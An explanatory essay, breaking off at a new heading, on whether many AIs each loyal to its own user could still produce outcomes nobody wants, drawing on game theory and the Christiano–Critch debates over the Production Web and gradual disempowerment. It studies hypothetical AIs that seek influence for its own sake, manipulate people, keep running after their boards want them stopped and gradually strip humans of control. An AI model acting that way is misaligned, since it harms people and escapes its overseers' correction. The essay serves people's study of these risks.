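# Would many AIs, each aligned to its own user, still produce outcomes nobody wants?

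## How sensible choices can add up to a result nobody wants

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Most work on it concerns one system and the people it serves. That leaves open what happens when many people and organisations each have their own loyal AI. The users still compete for customers, territory or votes, and competition can push them all to a result that each would have rejected. Loyal AIs might speed this up, but they might also be better than people at finding and keeping agreements that prevent it. Economists and game theorists studied the same problem among firms and states long before anyone raised it about AI, and most of the tools used in the dispute about AI come from their work.

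An AI's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. An AI is *aligned to its user* if it tries to do what its principal wants, whatever this does to others, so an AI that helps its principal ruin a rival is still aligned in this sense. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, though the result may not be good for any of them. An *outcome nobody wants* is one that every party ranks below another outcome they could have reached together. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-inefficient.

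The last definition excludes any outcome that somebody wants, even a harmful one. If one firm ends up with nearly everything, the result may be unfair, but the winner wants it. If two sellers agree to keep prices high, both benefit and their customers pay more. That is *collusion*, coordination that benefits those who take part and harms outsiders. It is in a way the opposite problem, because the harm comes from successful coordination rather than a failure to coordinate. An AI that fails its own principal is a separate problem, and it can do harm even without competitors.

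### Two firms with loyal AIs

Two rival firms each let an AI make business decisions and have people review them before they take effect. Review catches mistakes but slows the firm down. If both firms keep review, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that firm takes customers from its slower rival and earns 4, while the rival earns 1. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, neither catches the mistakes that review would have caught, and each earns 2.

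| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A drops review** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Firm A asks its AI whether to keep review. If B keeps review, dropping it raises A's earnings from 3 to 4. If B drops review, dropping it raises A's earnings from 1 to 2. A gains 1 either way, so its AI correctly advises dropping review without having to guess what B will do. Any other advice would cost A money. B's AI reasons the same way, so both firms drop review and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it.

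This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of the problem in game theory. Both firms dropping review is an equilibrium, because a firm that restores it alone falls from 2 to 1. Yet nobody wants this outcome, because both firms would prefer that both keep review. Neither AI made a mistake or deceived anyone, and a more capable AI giving the same kind of advice would give the same answer.

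### Two escapes

Suppose both firms accept a fine, f, for dropping review, and somebody can collect it. A firm that drops review then earns 4 − f if the other keeps it and 2 − f if the other drops it. A firm that keeps review earns 3 or 1 in those cases, so keeping it is better in both if f is above 1. The loyal AIs now advise keeping review, each firm earns 3, and nobody pays the fine. Both firms would vote for such a rule out of self-interest. Its weak point is detection. If an inspector catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to be above 2 to have the same effect.

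The other escape needs no inspector, only a future. Let the firms face the same choice round after round, and let each be able to see what the other did. Each keeps review as long as the other does, and one breach ends cooperation for good. Write d for how much the next round counts compared with this one. A low d can mean impatience, or a real chance that there will be no next round. Keeping review for ever is worth

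3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

A breach brings 4 once and 2 in every round after that, which is worth

4 + 2d + 2d² + … = 4 + 2d / (1 − d).

Keeping is at least as good when 3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d / (1 − d). Multiplying through by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2d, so d must be at least one half. A breach gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round, and the later losses match or outweigh the gain when the next round counts at least half as much as this one.

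Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two firms that distrust each other from the start can drop review in every round forever, and that is also an equilibrium. If both know which round is the last, cooperation fails from the start. Neither firm can be punished later for dropping review in the last round, so both drop it then. Because they will do so whatever happens in the round before, they have no reason to keep review in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

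### Alexander's multipolar traps

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave this problem its popular name in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for everything inhuman in modern civilisation. Alexander asks why a system that everyone hates keeps going. He blames the *multipolar trap*, a competition in which each party must give up something it values to keep up, so that all lose it and none gains.

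One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all of them wipes out the profit. A filter costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off and earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and start to copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the farms that still filter earn $300. This is the two-firm example with more players. He says military budgets follow the same logic, since every country would be richer if all disarmed, but none dares to go first.

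His example of the rats depends on natural selection, so no rat has to reason its way to the result. The rats live on an island with plenty of food and spend their days making art, until they have bred up to the limit of what the island can feed. Some then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of them die in each generation. The rats that keep making art leave fewer descendants, and eventually no rat makes art at all.

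Alexander then asks why life is not already much worse, and finds four restraints. Resources are sometimes plentiful, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the creatures nearby have more than enough food until they multiply. Physical limits also matter, since even a slave owner with no conscience gets more work from slaves who have eaten and slept. Many competitions reward people for serving others, so a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please its American buyers and offer terms that Ethiopians will accept. Finally, people coordinate, which for Alexander means making agreements and having some way to enforce them, such as a government, a school or a guild. He calls the first three "bad" reasons and coordination the only good one.

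Alexander expects technology to wear down all of them. Each new invention is another chance to trade something valuable for an advantage. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves instantly, which would remove the biological limit on population growth and use up any surplus. If a robot picks coffee better than a person, the plantation no longer needs to offer workers decent terms, and people without wages are not much use as customers either. The internet might improve coordination by letting people organise, but Alexander also sees people building markets that no authority can trace or stop. He thinks a superintelligence would be more powerful than everyone trying to restrain it.

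His remedy is therefore a "Gardener" over the whole universe, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is so far ahead that it can end competition permanently. If several competing entities reached that level at once, he writes, "we would be super-doomed". He does little to support this strong claim, and he does not ask whether several such AIs, each loyal to its own people, could make a binding agreement. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, among others, later applied the Moloch idea to that question. Moment's *Beware the Fires of Moloch* recounts how the name caught on in tech circles outside AI research. It reached a wider public through Daniel Schmachtenberger's talks on civilisational risk and through Liv Boeree, whose *TED talk on Moloch and AI* presents the trap as a threat to safe AI development.

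### Would a little unselfishness be enough?

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on Nintil, the blogger Artir argues that this view is too gloomy. He says Alexander seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that changing the figure to 95% is almost enough to change the conclusion. He adds that most dealings are repeated, and that people who meet again mostly learn to cooperate.

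To test the 95% figure on the two firms, suppose each gives its own earnings a weight of 0.95 and its rival's a weight of 0.05, and its AI faithfully adopts those weights. If the rival keeps review, keeping it too scores 3, while dropping it scores 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85. If the rival drops review, keeping it scores 1.15 and dropping it scores 2. Both firms therefore still drop it. Dropping review raises a firm's earnings by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2, so a firm holds back only if it cares about the rival at least half as much as about itself, which is a split of about 67 to 33. The threshold is only somewhat lower for the fish farmers. Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter and costs 999 neighbours $1 each, so he would leave it on only if he counted a neighbour's dollar as worth at least about 30 cents of his own.

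The 5% does make the two escapes slightly easier. The fine needed to keep both firms honest falls from 1 to about 0.9, and the next round has to count only about 0.46 times as much as this one, rather than 0.5.

Artir's solution for the lake is more convincing, and it does not depend on kindness. The farmers sign a contract that binds only if all thousand sign, and a court fines anyone who later stops filtering. Each farmer signs because the contract would bring them $700 a month instead of nothing. One stubborn farmer could still demand a payment from each of the others before signing. Artir treats this as a question of who gets what, since the lake yields $700,000 a month in total either way. This seems to overlook the possibility that several farmers hold out for more than the rest will pay. In that case nobody signs and the lake stays dirty. This is a *bargaining failure*, meaning that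 the parties fail to reach or keep an agreement that would have left all of them better off.

A contract enforced by a court is also what Alexander means by coordination. He and Artir disagree about scale. Artir prefers many overlapping institutions, each built around a particular lake, street or industry, to one benevolent ruler, and thinks the ruler would be harder to build. But the rats are still a problem for this view. If competitors who spare their rivals leave fewer successors, they die out before they can build any institutions, unless the institutions already exist. Artir concedes that self-copying minds and a badly designed superintelligence are unsolved cases.

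In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a better factual case for the reply. He goes through Alexander's examples and points out that the worst rarely happens: poison does not keep turning up in the coffee, most communities get most people to contribute, and most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy. Alexander's traps take full effect only under perfect competition, with many identical sellers, free entry and complete information, and real markets are rarely like that. This is good evidence against despair about the present. But Mowshowitz says the argument would not hold against an artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimiser, so it is weak evidence about the case Alexander feared most.

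### One power or many

The idea of a single power that ends competition is older than Alexander's essay. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined human minds uploaded to computers that outsource one mental function after another to specialised modules because this is cheaper. Minds that keep doing their own thinking lose ground. The result could be a rich and busy world with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery. Bostrom did not predict either outcome. He saw no strong reason to assume that evolution favours such paths, or that it doesn't, but he argued that if it does, only a single power able to end competition, which he called a *singleton*, could prevent them.

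*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could stop arms races, or reshape the pressures that determine which kinds of mind multiply. In the two-firm example, the singleton collects the fine, and neither firm can escape it by moving to a rival jurisdiction. The lack of rivals also makes a singleton dangerous. When one state goes bad, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it or serve as a model for reform, but a bad singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

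His concept of a singleton covers more than a world government or a ruling machine. A democratic world republic would count. So would a self-enforcing moral code, if it were detailed enough to coordinate the world's behaviour and enough agents followed it and favoured others who did. A sufficiently broad and enforceable agreement among many loyal AIs could therefore be a singleton, without any of them ruling the rest.

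The economist Robin Hanson has similar expectations but is far less troubled by them. He recognizes that competition can be wasteful, and Bostrom cites his 1998 model in which, without a singleton, rival colonists burn up the resources of space in their race to claim them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a fast-growing economy of emulated human minds that copy themselves freely and compete until wages fall close to subsistence. Alexander calls this "Robin Hanson's nightmare", but adds that Hanson does not call it one. Hanson thinks a crowded future of many competing and diverse minds can still be good, because poor and hard-working lives can be worth living and there would be a great many of them.

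Much of this disagreement is about whose preferences count. People alive today might much prefer a future with fewer minds and more leisure to Hanson's. But if the emulated minds in his crowded world are glad to exist, they might disagree, and then that world is no longer an outcome nobody wants.

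## The 2019–2021 dispute over whether aligning each AI is enough

Between 2019 and 2021, a handful of AI researchers debated whether a world full of AIs could end in disaster even if each AI served its own principal. They focused on systems that companies might deploy, and argued mostly in posts and comments on two linked forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

### Christiano's two failures

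Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an influential early description of a disaster with many AIs and no single villain. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted the usual picture of one malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise, and described two other ways to fail. In the first, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, and not much better at reaching others. People can use trial and error to find the message that gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not to learn whether electing her would bring about the society he wants. Over time, the measurable goals displace the real ones. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking the money is having an effect. A state that tries to slow down falls behind economically and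 militarily.

The second failure starts in training, when developers search through enormous numbers of possible policies (ways for an AI to behave) and keep those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because scoring well is how it gains influence. AIs with such policies stay useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock leaves people unable to recover from many systems failing together, and then they stop cooperating.

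Competition matters in this essay, but its AIs are not aligned with their principals. In the first part they pursue a stand-in for what their principals want, and in the second they pursue influence. Christiano called these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and he repeated the condition when the researcher Wei Dai offered other scenarios. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he defined intent alignment as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. So the essay is not evidence that AIs aligned to their users would produce an outcome nobody wants.

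In 2019 Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the 2021 interview he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure already accounts for the chance that people succeed.

He never thought that alignment would solve every problem. He told Filan that people who dislike what AIs are doing may have no other efficient way to get work done, so opting out could be a very hard coordination problem. He also expected societies run largely by AIs to face their own wars, but he thought dealing with them would mostly be up to those societies.

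Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a more benign world of many AIs in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI develops as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or checking a design for faults. Some services build new ones, so AI can speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. People choose among competing services and can use one to check another. This arrangement removes much of the danger from a single AI with plans for the world, but it does less about rivalry among the buyers, who can still use the services to compete in a race they all regret. A later reviewer of Critch's post credited Drexler with having already seen that the structure of a society can cause such problems without any agent taking over, but said nobody cared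 because his report was unreadable.

### The Production Web

On 31 March 2021 Andrew Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its main story, about a *Production Web*, tech companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flow and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, and firms that don't adopt it begin to fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and trade more and more with one another, until together they can run without outside supplies. One of them then builds software that can also do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human staff have left with generous payoffs.

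People are happy at first, because goods are plentiful and cheap. The firms find banks too slow and pay each other in digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts can't help, because antitrust law requires harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to switch off. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humans go extinct.

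Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the strict ones relax their rules or lose importance. In every version, automation still increases, and humans lose control and go extinct. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a social process that continues whichever people, firms or AIs carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front can change several times, but the group still reaches the same restaurant. Competitive pressure keeps the Production Web on course by rewarding faster producers and eliminating slower ones.

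He compares two kinds of intervention. The first ensures that each agent has a strong enough preference against sidelining or killing people. The second changes the process by lowering competitive pressure to a tolerable level and giving competitors more cooperative ways to deal with one another. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that someone still has to work out what level of pressure is tolerable. Changing the process may be easier than changing the agents, just as it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to pull one person away from it.

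The rewritten versions are weaker evidence than they seem because Critch wrote all of them and gave them the same ending. They illustrate what a robust process would be but don't show that this one is robust. Critch also assumes in them that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient option. The reviewer who praised Drexler objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel.

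In the fastest version, automated trading organisations dominate the economy within about a year, and three of them start covering the Earth with factories. They agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. These AIs coordinate successfully and everyone outside the agreement dies, so this part of the story is about collusion rather than a bargaining failure.

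### Are the automated companies loyal?

In the comments, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that this is an ordinary alignment failure, because these AIs are not aligned with their own users and owners. Christiano agreed. He wrote that competition explains why firms produce and reinvest so much, but doesn't determine what becomes of the proceeds. He asked why shareholders would end up with nothing if every machine in their company aimed to benefit them, and why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. He also asked why loyal AIs would secure electricity for factories but not food and air for their owners.

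Critch replied with a more detailed story. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants but slows the company down. Rivals are cutting such meetings, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to reach a deal.

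Christiano still called this AI misaligned. His standard examples of misalignment included an AI that keeps him happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what he really wants, and an AI that takes his property and doesn't give it back when he asks.

The two sides were partly describing different moments. An AI that warns its board honestly and then obeys an instruction to stop checking in is aligned to its user. The boards that give this instruction are in the same position as the two firms that drop review. That explains hasty decisions and worse companies. Extinction would require the companies to keep going after their boards want them to stop, and an AI that keeps going at that point is failing its user.

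Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost 0. In the same way, many small lapses, each acceptable to the board, could add up to a company that no longer serves anyone. Christiano agreed that alignment comes in degrees, but he thought the AIs in the story knew of actions that would be much better for their principals and didn't care, which is a large lapse. The multiplication also assumes that nobody corrects lapses along the way, which is false if the board can still reverse bad decisions.

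Another participant suspected that the disagreement was really about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned when the board gives up the meetings. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

Another comment challenged his assumption that companies exist to benefit their shareholders. In practice they try to raise the share price, and they can do that by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives or ruining a competitor whose shares the same person owns. An AI that maximises the share price could therefore leave shareholders worse off. Whether it is aligned to them depends on whether they wanted a high share price or the good life they expected the money to buy.

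### What it costs to look after people

Even with loyal AIs, competition could ruin people if looking after them took so many resources that whoever stopped would outcompete the rest. Christiano thought it would take very few. In his example, others save and reinvest 99% of their income, while you save 95% and spend the rest. He wrote that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of it will have fallen by about half.

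The loss is smaller than that if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. Your growth rate is then 95/99 of everyone else's. When the economy has grown by a factor G, your wealth has grown by G^(95/99), and your share is the following fraction of what it was:

G^(95/99) / G = G^(−4/99).

For G = 10,000 this is about 0.69, so your share falls by 31%, but you are still almost 6,900 times as rich as when you started. Your share halves only when G reaches 2^(99/4), or roughly 28 million.

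The correction strengthens Christiano's argument, since the penalty for spending is even lower than he thought. But it doesn't show that spending 5% is enough. Someone who had to spend half of their income would keep only about 1% of their original share after the same growth. The calculation also leaves out theft and conquest. Christiano thought competition would most obviously do harm through war or insecure property, and he wanted to discuss the treaties that people or their AIs would try to arrange.

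Critch accepted that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could bring a real advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve those values. In one of them, a group that cares only about efficiency and power forms too gradually to alarm the leaders. The group makes its culture more productive, and the other culture has to copy it. He drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members share the same values coordinate better than groups with mixed values.

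Christiano asked why the power-seekers would get ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. In his example, an American widget maker that gives its methods to Chinese firms does worse than one that charges for them, so he saw no reason for the American and Chinese widget industries to join forces against their own countries. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies whose owners care about people can make the same deal.

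### Would governments stop the race?

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued that a few governments could end such a race. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers are honest, he wrote, they will tell leaders that unregulated competition is going to kill them along with everyone else. The governments are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to bear the cost of slowing down. Shulman compared their motive to the fear that has prevented nuclear war, a stronger motive than the concern for others that drives climate policy. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before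 anyone could stop them.

Critch asked Shulman for a probability and offered his own. He put at least 10% on a race to the bottom this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power. He had lowered both estimates over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments had begun pressing to regulate the industry. He gave no calculation for either estimate. The AIs in his race-to-the-bottom scenario need not be loyal, so the 10% doesn't estimate how often loyal AIs would fail.

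Shulman gave no number in return. He thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned AI advisers, but probably wouldn't. He also saw competition as the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought the Production Web needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and is not very plausible with only one. Critch agreed. Much of the remaining dispute was about where new researchers should work. Critch thought tech companies would work on alignment anyway, because they want their systems to do as they ask, so newcomers should study cooperation. Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try to align their systems and fail.

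Kosoy thought it plausible that solving alignment would also solve cooperation. People with aligned AIs could have them design more cooperative ones, and an AI would have reason to become cooperative if there was even a small chance that others would do the same. But an AI that cooperates no matter what its rival does gives the rival a reason to exploit it. The idea works if each AI can make its cooperation depend on the other's and can check that the other has done the same.

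### How capable AIs could fail to agree

Shulman's argument relies on the parties reaching a deal whenever one would benefit them all. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale, has studied why they might fail to do so. Its work draws on an old question in political science about why states go to war when a settlement would spare both sides the losses.

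One reason is hidden information. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 in a war, whoever won. Country A is either weak, with a 50% chance of winning, or strong, with a 90% chance. War is therefore worth 30 to a weak A and 70 to a strong one. B's AI thinks there is a 20% chance that A is strong. It can't find out by asking, because a weak A would also claim to be strong.

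If B offers 70, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B expects −10. A has an 80% chance of being weak, so the low offer is worth an average of 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 10 = 54 to B. That is more than 30, so B's loyal AI recommends the low offer. One time in five this leads to war, even though neither AI has made a mistake and a split of 71 to 29 would have left both countries better off. They could avoid the war if A could prove its strength without revealing military secrets.

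The risk of war shrinks as war becomes more destructive, which supports Shulman. If war did more than 140 in damage to B instead of 20, the high offer would be better, and B's AI would recommend it. Hidden information therefore explains limited wars more convincingly than it does wars that both sides expect to end in extinction.

Rash commitments can cause a war even when neither side hides anything. Suppose two equally strong countries, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100, and war is worth 30 to each. If A visibly commits to fight unless it gets 60, B does best to accept the remaining 40. But B can also gain by committing first. If both commit before hearing from the other, they go to war, although both would have done better by sharing the territory.

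Jesse Clifton, who presented the Center's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, suggested a more careful kind of commitment in forum discussions collected in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*. Under it, an AI would promise to agree on the facts with any future bargaining partner, then apply an accepted rule for dividing the gains. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, thought this might be reasonable. But other commitments had looked good to him and turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to believe this one was safe.

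Clifton also described a scenario to Shulman in the comments on Critch's post. It was a variant of Critch's *Flash War*, in which two countries set their detection systems to retaliate automatically with everything they have, and one system malfunctions. In Clifton's variant, the AIs are mostly loyal, and leaders let them make military decisions because they mistakenly believe the AIs are extremely good at it. The AIs make hair-trigger threats, tell their leaders about them and sincerely recommend the plan. Then something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene.

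Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over control so completely to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons on its own shouldn't be awful at forecasting this kind of war, so it would warn its leaders beforehand. Clifton was less sure, because leaders might trust an AI with a war after it had done well at other tasks, and competition could make them deploy it before anyone had tested it properly. Clifton's variant does describe a catastrophe without disloyal AIs, but only by assuming the AIs are bad at something their principals badly need.

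### Judging an AI by what its principal wanted

When Kosoy and Christiano called the companies' AIs misaligned, Critch asked whether they had found a disloyal decision or were reasoning backwards from the disaster. Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, explains why the second approach fails. Nobody can observe intentions directly, so after almost any disaster people can say that they never intended it. Misalignment then becomes an untestable explanation for every failure. Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to alignment, because an aligned AI can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none.

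Großmann would set the alignment target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time. He imagines an AI that in 2000 invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers later caused severe harm, that AI would count as misaligned under a test based only on consequences, even though it had done what people wanted.

By this standard, whether Critch's automated chief executive is aligned depends on what the board wanted when it gave its instructions. If the AI went faster because the board told it to, it was aligned to its user, even if the race ended badly. It was misaligned if it carried on after the board told it to stop, even if the company prospered. Christiano's objection still holds, because he pointed to particular decisions, such as keeping property that the owner wants back.

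Großmann also argues that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. He cites experiments in which groups of AIs behaved worse than one would expect from their training or individual preferences. He concedes, however, that none of these studies establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

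## Gradual loss of human influence, and the case that aligned AIs would prevent it

The Production Web was a story about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because none of them could run without people. If machines take over the work, these institutions would no longer depend on people, who could then gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power.

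### What changes when nobody needs people

A firm today needs workers, so it has to offer them something, and it sells mostly to people who live on wages. Once AIs can do the work more cheaply, the firm stops hiring. People without wages stop mattering to it as customers, and it sells more of its output to other automated firms. Managers also hand their decisions to AIs, as in the Production Web.

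Governments depend on taxes from workers and on soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. A government that taxes AI companies and has automated its police can ignore its citizens more safely. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and recommends taxing AI soon, before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens but give them little political say, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

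Beliefs that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out, because a culture needed living, working people to carry it on. But if AIs do the work and write most of the books and slogans, a movement that urges people to step aside for machines can spread without making its society poorer.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Voters might use the state to rein in companies, but by then the state depends on those companies' taxes. The companies can also pay for lobbying and for media that make further automation look sensible. A politician who wants to keep people involved has to persuade voters who get their news from AIs and explain why a rival country is growing faster.

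People could start losing influence well before AIs replace whole occupations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that workers will probably compete first with teams of people and AIs. If the people in those teams let the AI's judgment replace their own, and the teams still win because they are faster, more and more work will reflect values that the people doing it don't hold.

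David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, wrote in forum replies that even fully aligned personal representatives might not solve people's collective problems, though he isn't certain. He compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city of humans, who stand for AIs. Some humans sincerely represent the monkeys, but others pursue their own growth and get rich faster. They bid up the price of land until even monkeys with index funds have to sell, then go broke paying rent. The analogy doesn't quite fit his claim, because it includes powerful humans who work for no monkey. If every human worked for some monkey, the profits would go to monkeys, though perhaps to very few of them.

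*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example, set on an imaginary Friday in San Francisco. Three competing reservation AIs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise for tables that don't exist. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, although every AI has done its job. A cancellation fee would probably fix this, but states have no common authority that could impose a similar penalty.

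Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI policy, called this kind of danger *structural risk* in 2019. They argued that people who look only for accidents and misuse miss how AI changes everyone's incentives. For example, better sensors and data analysis might make nuclear submarines easier to find, giving each side more reason to strike first in a crisis. Their argument supports Kulveit's by challenging the assumption that reliable AI in responsible hands is enough to prevent such dangers.

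### Who would actually lose control?

The strongest objection came from Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he grants that most people could lose out but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, anyone can make more AIs cheaply, which pushes those wages down, and governments can tax what is left.

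He also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost everything. Like Shulman, he expects honest AI advisers to warn them, and he thinks they deal with each other often enough to benefit from cooperating. Davidson thinks all people could lose control even if alignment is solved, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, gradual disempowerment is mainly a risk that some people lose power to others. A few shareholders and officials might end up ruling, which they would want even if it were dreadful for everyone else.

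Kulveit replied that Davidson puts too much trust in formal power. Britain's tax office descends from customs collectors of about the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The office still collects in the king's name, but he no longer decides much about it. Kulveit thinks chief executives and ministers are often in a similar position and serve their institution more than they steer it. A government's AIs might be loyal to the state as an institution, and then its leaders would end up rubber-stamping the AIs' decisions. If the AIs were loyal to the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight that.

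Another commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI's execution showed later kings what might happen to them if they resisted. The history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than like a gradual loss of power.

Kulveit's point about institutions still holds, because an AI whose principal is an organisation can be aligned to its user without being aligned to any person. But he does not explain why the people at the top would set their AIs up that way, or why they would keep them that way after seeing the result. He is also partly right about property. He argued that shares protect people only as long as the state enforces ownership, and Davidson answered that this is already true. But workers who lose their savings today can still earn a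 wage, while people who live only on dividends can't.

### Would people see it coming?

Davidson's objection depends on people getting good advice and acting on it. Wei Dai had questioned this in 2018, arguing that an aligned AI could amplify its user's mistakes. People's values work fairly well in familiar circumstances. An AI that quickly gives them new powers and choices could put them in very unfamiliar ones, and then faithfully carry out judgments they would once have rejected.

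Davidson made a similar argument against his own view. Companies might sell AIs that flatter their users, and governments might prefer AIs that justify what they already do, so people would never get the warnings. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. AIs have to be truthful where people can check their answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. The companies' employees would also want honest answers.

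Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that AIs would stay loyal. He argued in 2023 that AIs vary, that developers copy the successful ones, and that natural selection will therefore favour selfish AIs. But selection removes loyalty only if loyalty makes AIs less successful. An AI that competes as hard as any other and gives what it gains to its owner should be copied just as often.

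Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that every feedback in Kulveit's scenario makes things worse and nobody fights back. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology does, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can start the run that ruins it. This is a good reason to doubt that people would let a disaster unfold without resisting, but a weaker reason to expect their resistance to succeed.

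Even people who see the danger may find that avoiding it means giving up too much. Duvenaud describes the sacrifice needed to coordinate as a tax, and thinks people might walk into a trap "with eyes wide open" if it is high. It also matters whether the loss is one-time or continuing. A country that gives up 5% of its wealth once, and then grows as fast as an equal rival, stays 5% behind. A continuing loss keeps lowering the country's share of total wealth, as in Christiano's example of the person who saves less than everyone else. If that loss is large, both countries would have to agree to accept it.

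### Treaties that AIs negotiate and police

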